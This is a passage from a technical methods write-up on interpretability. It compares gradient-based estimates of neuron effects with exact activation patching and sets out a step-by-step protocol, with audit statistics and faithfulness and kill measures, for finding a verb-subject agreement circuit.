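We also can't be sure that nonlinearity is the cause. For direction words in four layers of π₀.₅, the estimates ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0013, while the exact effects ranged from −0.05 to −0.35. The study suggests a threshold or saturation, but a faulty derivative could produce the same gap. The code that locates layers and defines the metric is specific to each model, and the models may have run in mixed precision. A ratio test on one of those four layers would distinguish these explanations.

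Agreement can be just as poor in a language model. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on the name task, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.006 between estimated and exact effects. In Pythia models, Kramár and colleagues found that screening was only somewhat less effective with two unrelated texts than with carefully matched prompts.

### A protocol for one patching study

Suppose a researcher wants to find the MLP neurons that a model uses to match verbs to subjects. The model has 600,000 neurons, and there are 100 prompt pairs. At the speeds that Zhang and colleagues measured on Gemma-2-9B, patching every neuron on every pair would take roughly 60 to 150 hours. A researcher who has time for this should patch them all, and would then need only the final joint test. Patching about 1,000 attention heads on the same pairs would take less than half an hour.

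If exhaustive patching is too slow, the researcher first chooses the metric (a logit difference), the base point (the clean run) and the smallest average effect that counts as important, say 0.05 logits. A researcher who chose this threshold after seeing the results could easily raise it until the effects the approximation missed no longer counted as important.

The first check is to patch 20 neurons with their own values, which should change nothing, and then run the ratio test on them. These neurons should have fairly large estimates, because rounding error would swamp small ones. If the ratio doesn't approach 1, the researcher has to find the bug before going on.

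The researcher next runs a pilot at full perturbation size. They rank the neurons by estimate, divide them into ten groups, draw 30 from each group across early, middle and late layers, and patch each sampled neuron on ten prompt pairs. A few large effects can determine an overall correlation, so it is better to examine the error in each group and count the estimates with the wrong sign. If the estimates agree with the exact effects as poorly as they did for π₀.₅, the researcher should give up on gradient estimates. One alternative, from Kramár and colleagues, is to run exact patches on blocks of neurons and then search within the blocks that have large effects.

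If the pilot goes well, the researcher diagnoses the remaining errors. Running the opposite perturbation on the 30 worst-estimated neurons shows whether even-order or odd-order terms cause them. (The reliability score would take longer per neuron than an exact patch.) To find other neurons that may have similar errors, the researcher can also take gradients at the corrupted run and flag 1,000 neurons that rank low with the clean gradient but high with the corrupted one. The pilot results show whether the flagged neurons tend to have large errors.

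Zhang and Wang propose applying second-order corrections only to flagged components. They report that this achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation on GPT-2's name task. But their flagging score already contains the second-order term, so calculating the score for every head includes the work of correcting every head. In this study, it is simpler to patch the 1,000 top-ranked and 1,000 flagged neurons exactly on all 100 pairs. A shared correction for the other neurons is worth adding only if the study will report their effects and the correction reduces the error on pilot neurons that the researcher didn't use to calculate it.

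The random audit covers the remaining 598,000 neurons. Suppose the researcher patches 300 of them on all 100 pairs and none has an effect as large as 0.05 logits. Then, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the remaining neurons are misses, though that could still be nearly 6,000 neurons. The random-subset test limits how large a missed effect could be. With effects like those in the earlier example, 20,000 runs would rule out any missed effect above about 0.035 logits, provided that effects roughly add up and vary little between prompts. The researcher can check whether effects roughly add up by patching small groups of verified neurons together and comparing the result with the sum of their exact effects. If the audit finds a miss, the researcher should look for its cause, patch other neurons with the same symptoms and then draw a new sample.

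Suppose 60 neurons turn out to be important. The last step is to test them together on new prompts, because individual effects needn't add up to the effect of a circuit. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, define two measures for this:

faithfulness = (Y_out − Y_all) / (Y − Y_all),

kill = (Y − Y_in) / (Y − Y_all).

Y is the average logit difference in the intact model. Y_all is its value with every candidate neuron patched, Y_out with every neuron outside the circuit patched, and Y_in with only the circuit patched. If Y = 4, Y_all = 1, Y_out = 3.4 and Y_in = 2.5, faithfulness is (3.4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.8 and kill is (4 − 2.5)/(4 − 1) = 0.5. The two would be equal if the neurons' effects were additive. The circuit alone preserves 80% of the behaviour, but patching it removes only 50%, so other neurons can probably produce part of the behaviour when the circuit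 is patched. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a measure called completeness, which equals 1 minus kill if the activations are replaced in the same way.

A joint patch includes interactions that individual estimates leave out, as do Gelaro and Zhu's removal experiments in forecasting. In GPT-2's name circuit, for example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an effect of 0.74 for the backup heads and 0.14 for the name movers. When they held varying sets of later heads at their clean values to keep those heads from compensating, the name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups. If kill is low, the researcher should therefore repeat the screening with the circuit patched out to look for backups.

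A high kill could also mean that the circuit contains neurons the model needs for any task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average kill that the same circuit causes on other tasks, and call the result net. If patching the 60 neurons gives an average kill of 0.1 on other tasks, net is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

Comparing the circuit with other sets of the same size also helps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges. Every circuit outperforms all 100 of its random sets, so this test is probably too easy. Comparing the circuit with the next 60 neurons in the ranking would be a harder test.

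The table shows what the researcher should report from each step.

| Step | Forward passes | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative test | 300 | The ratio at each perturbation size, and the number format |
| Pilot | 3,000 | The sampling method, and the errors and wrong signs in each group |
| Diagnostic | 300 | The type of error, and how well the flag found large errors in the pilot |
| Correction | 200,000 | The exact effects, the number of false positives, and which figures are still estimates |
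| Random audit | 51,000 | The threshold, sample size and misses found, both upper limits, and the check that effects add up |
| Joint test | 21,000 | Faithfulness, kill and net on new prompts, with results for the comparison sets |

This comes to about 276,000 forward passes, less than 0.5% of the 60 million needed to patch everything. Nearly three-quarters of these passes are for the top-ranked and flagged neurons. A researcher who is short of time should patch fewer of those neurons and keep the audit, because the other steps provide little evidence about what the screening missed.
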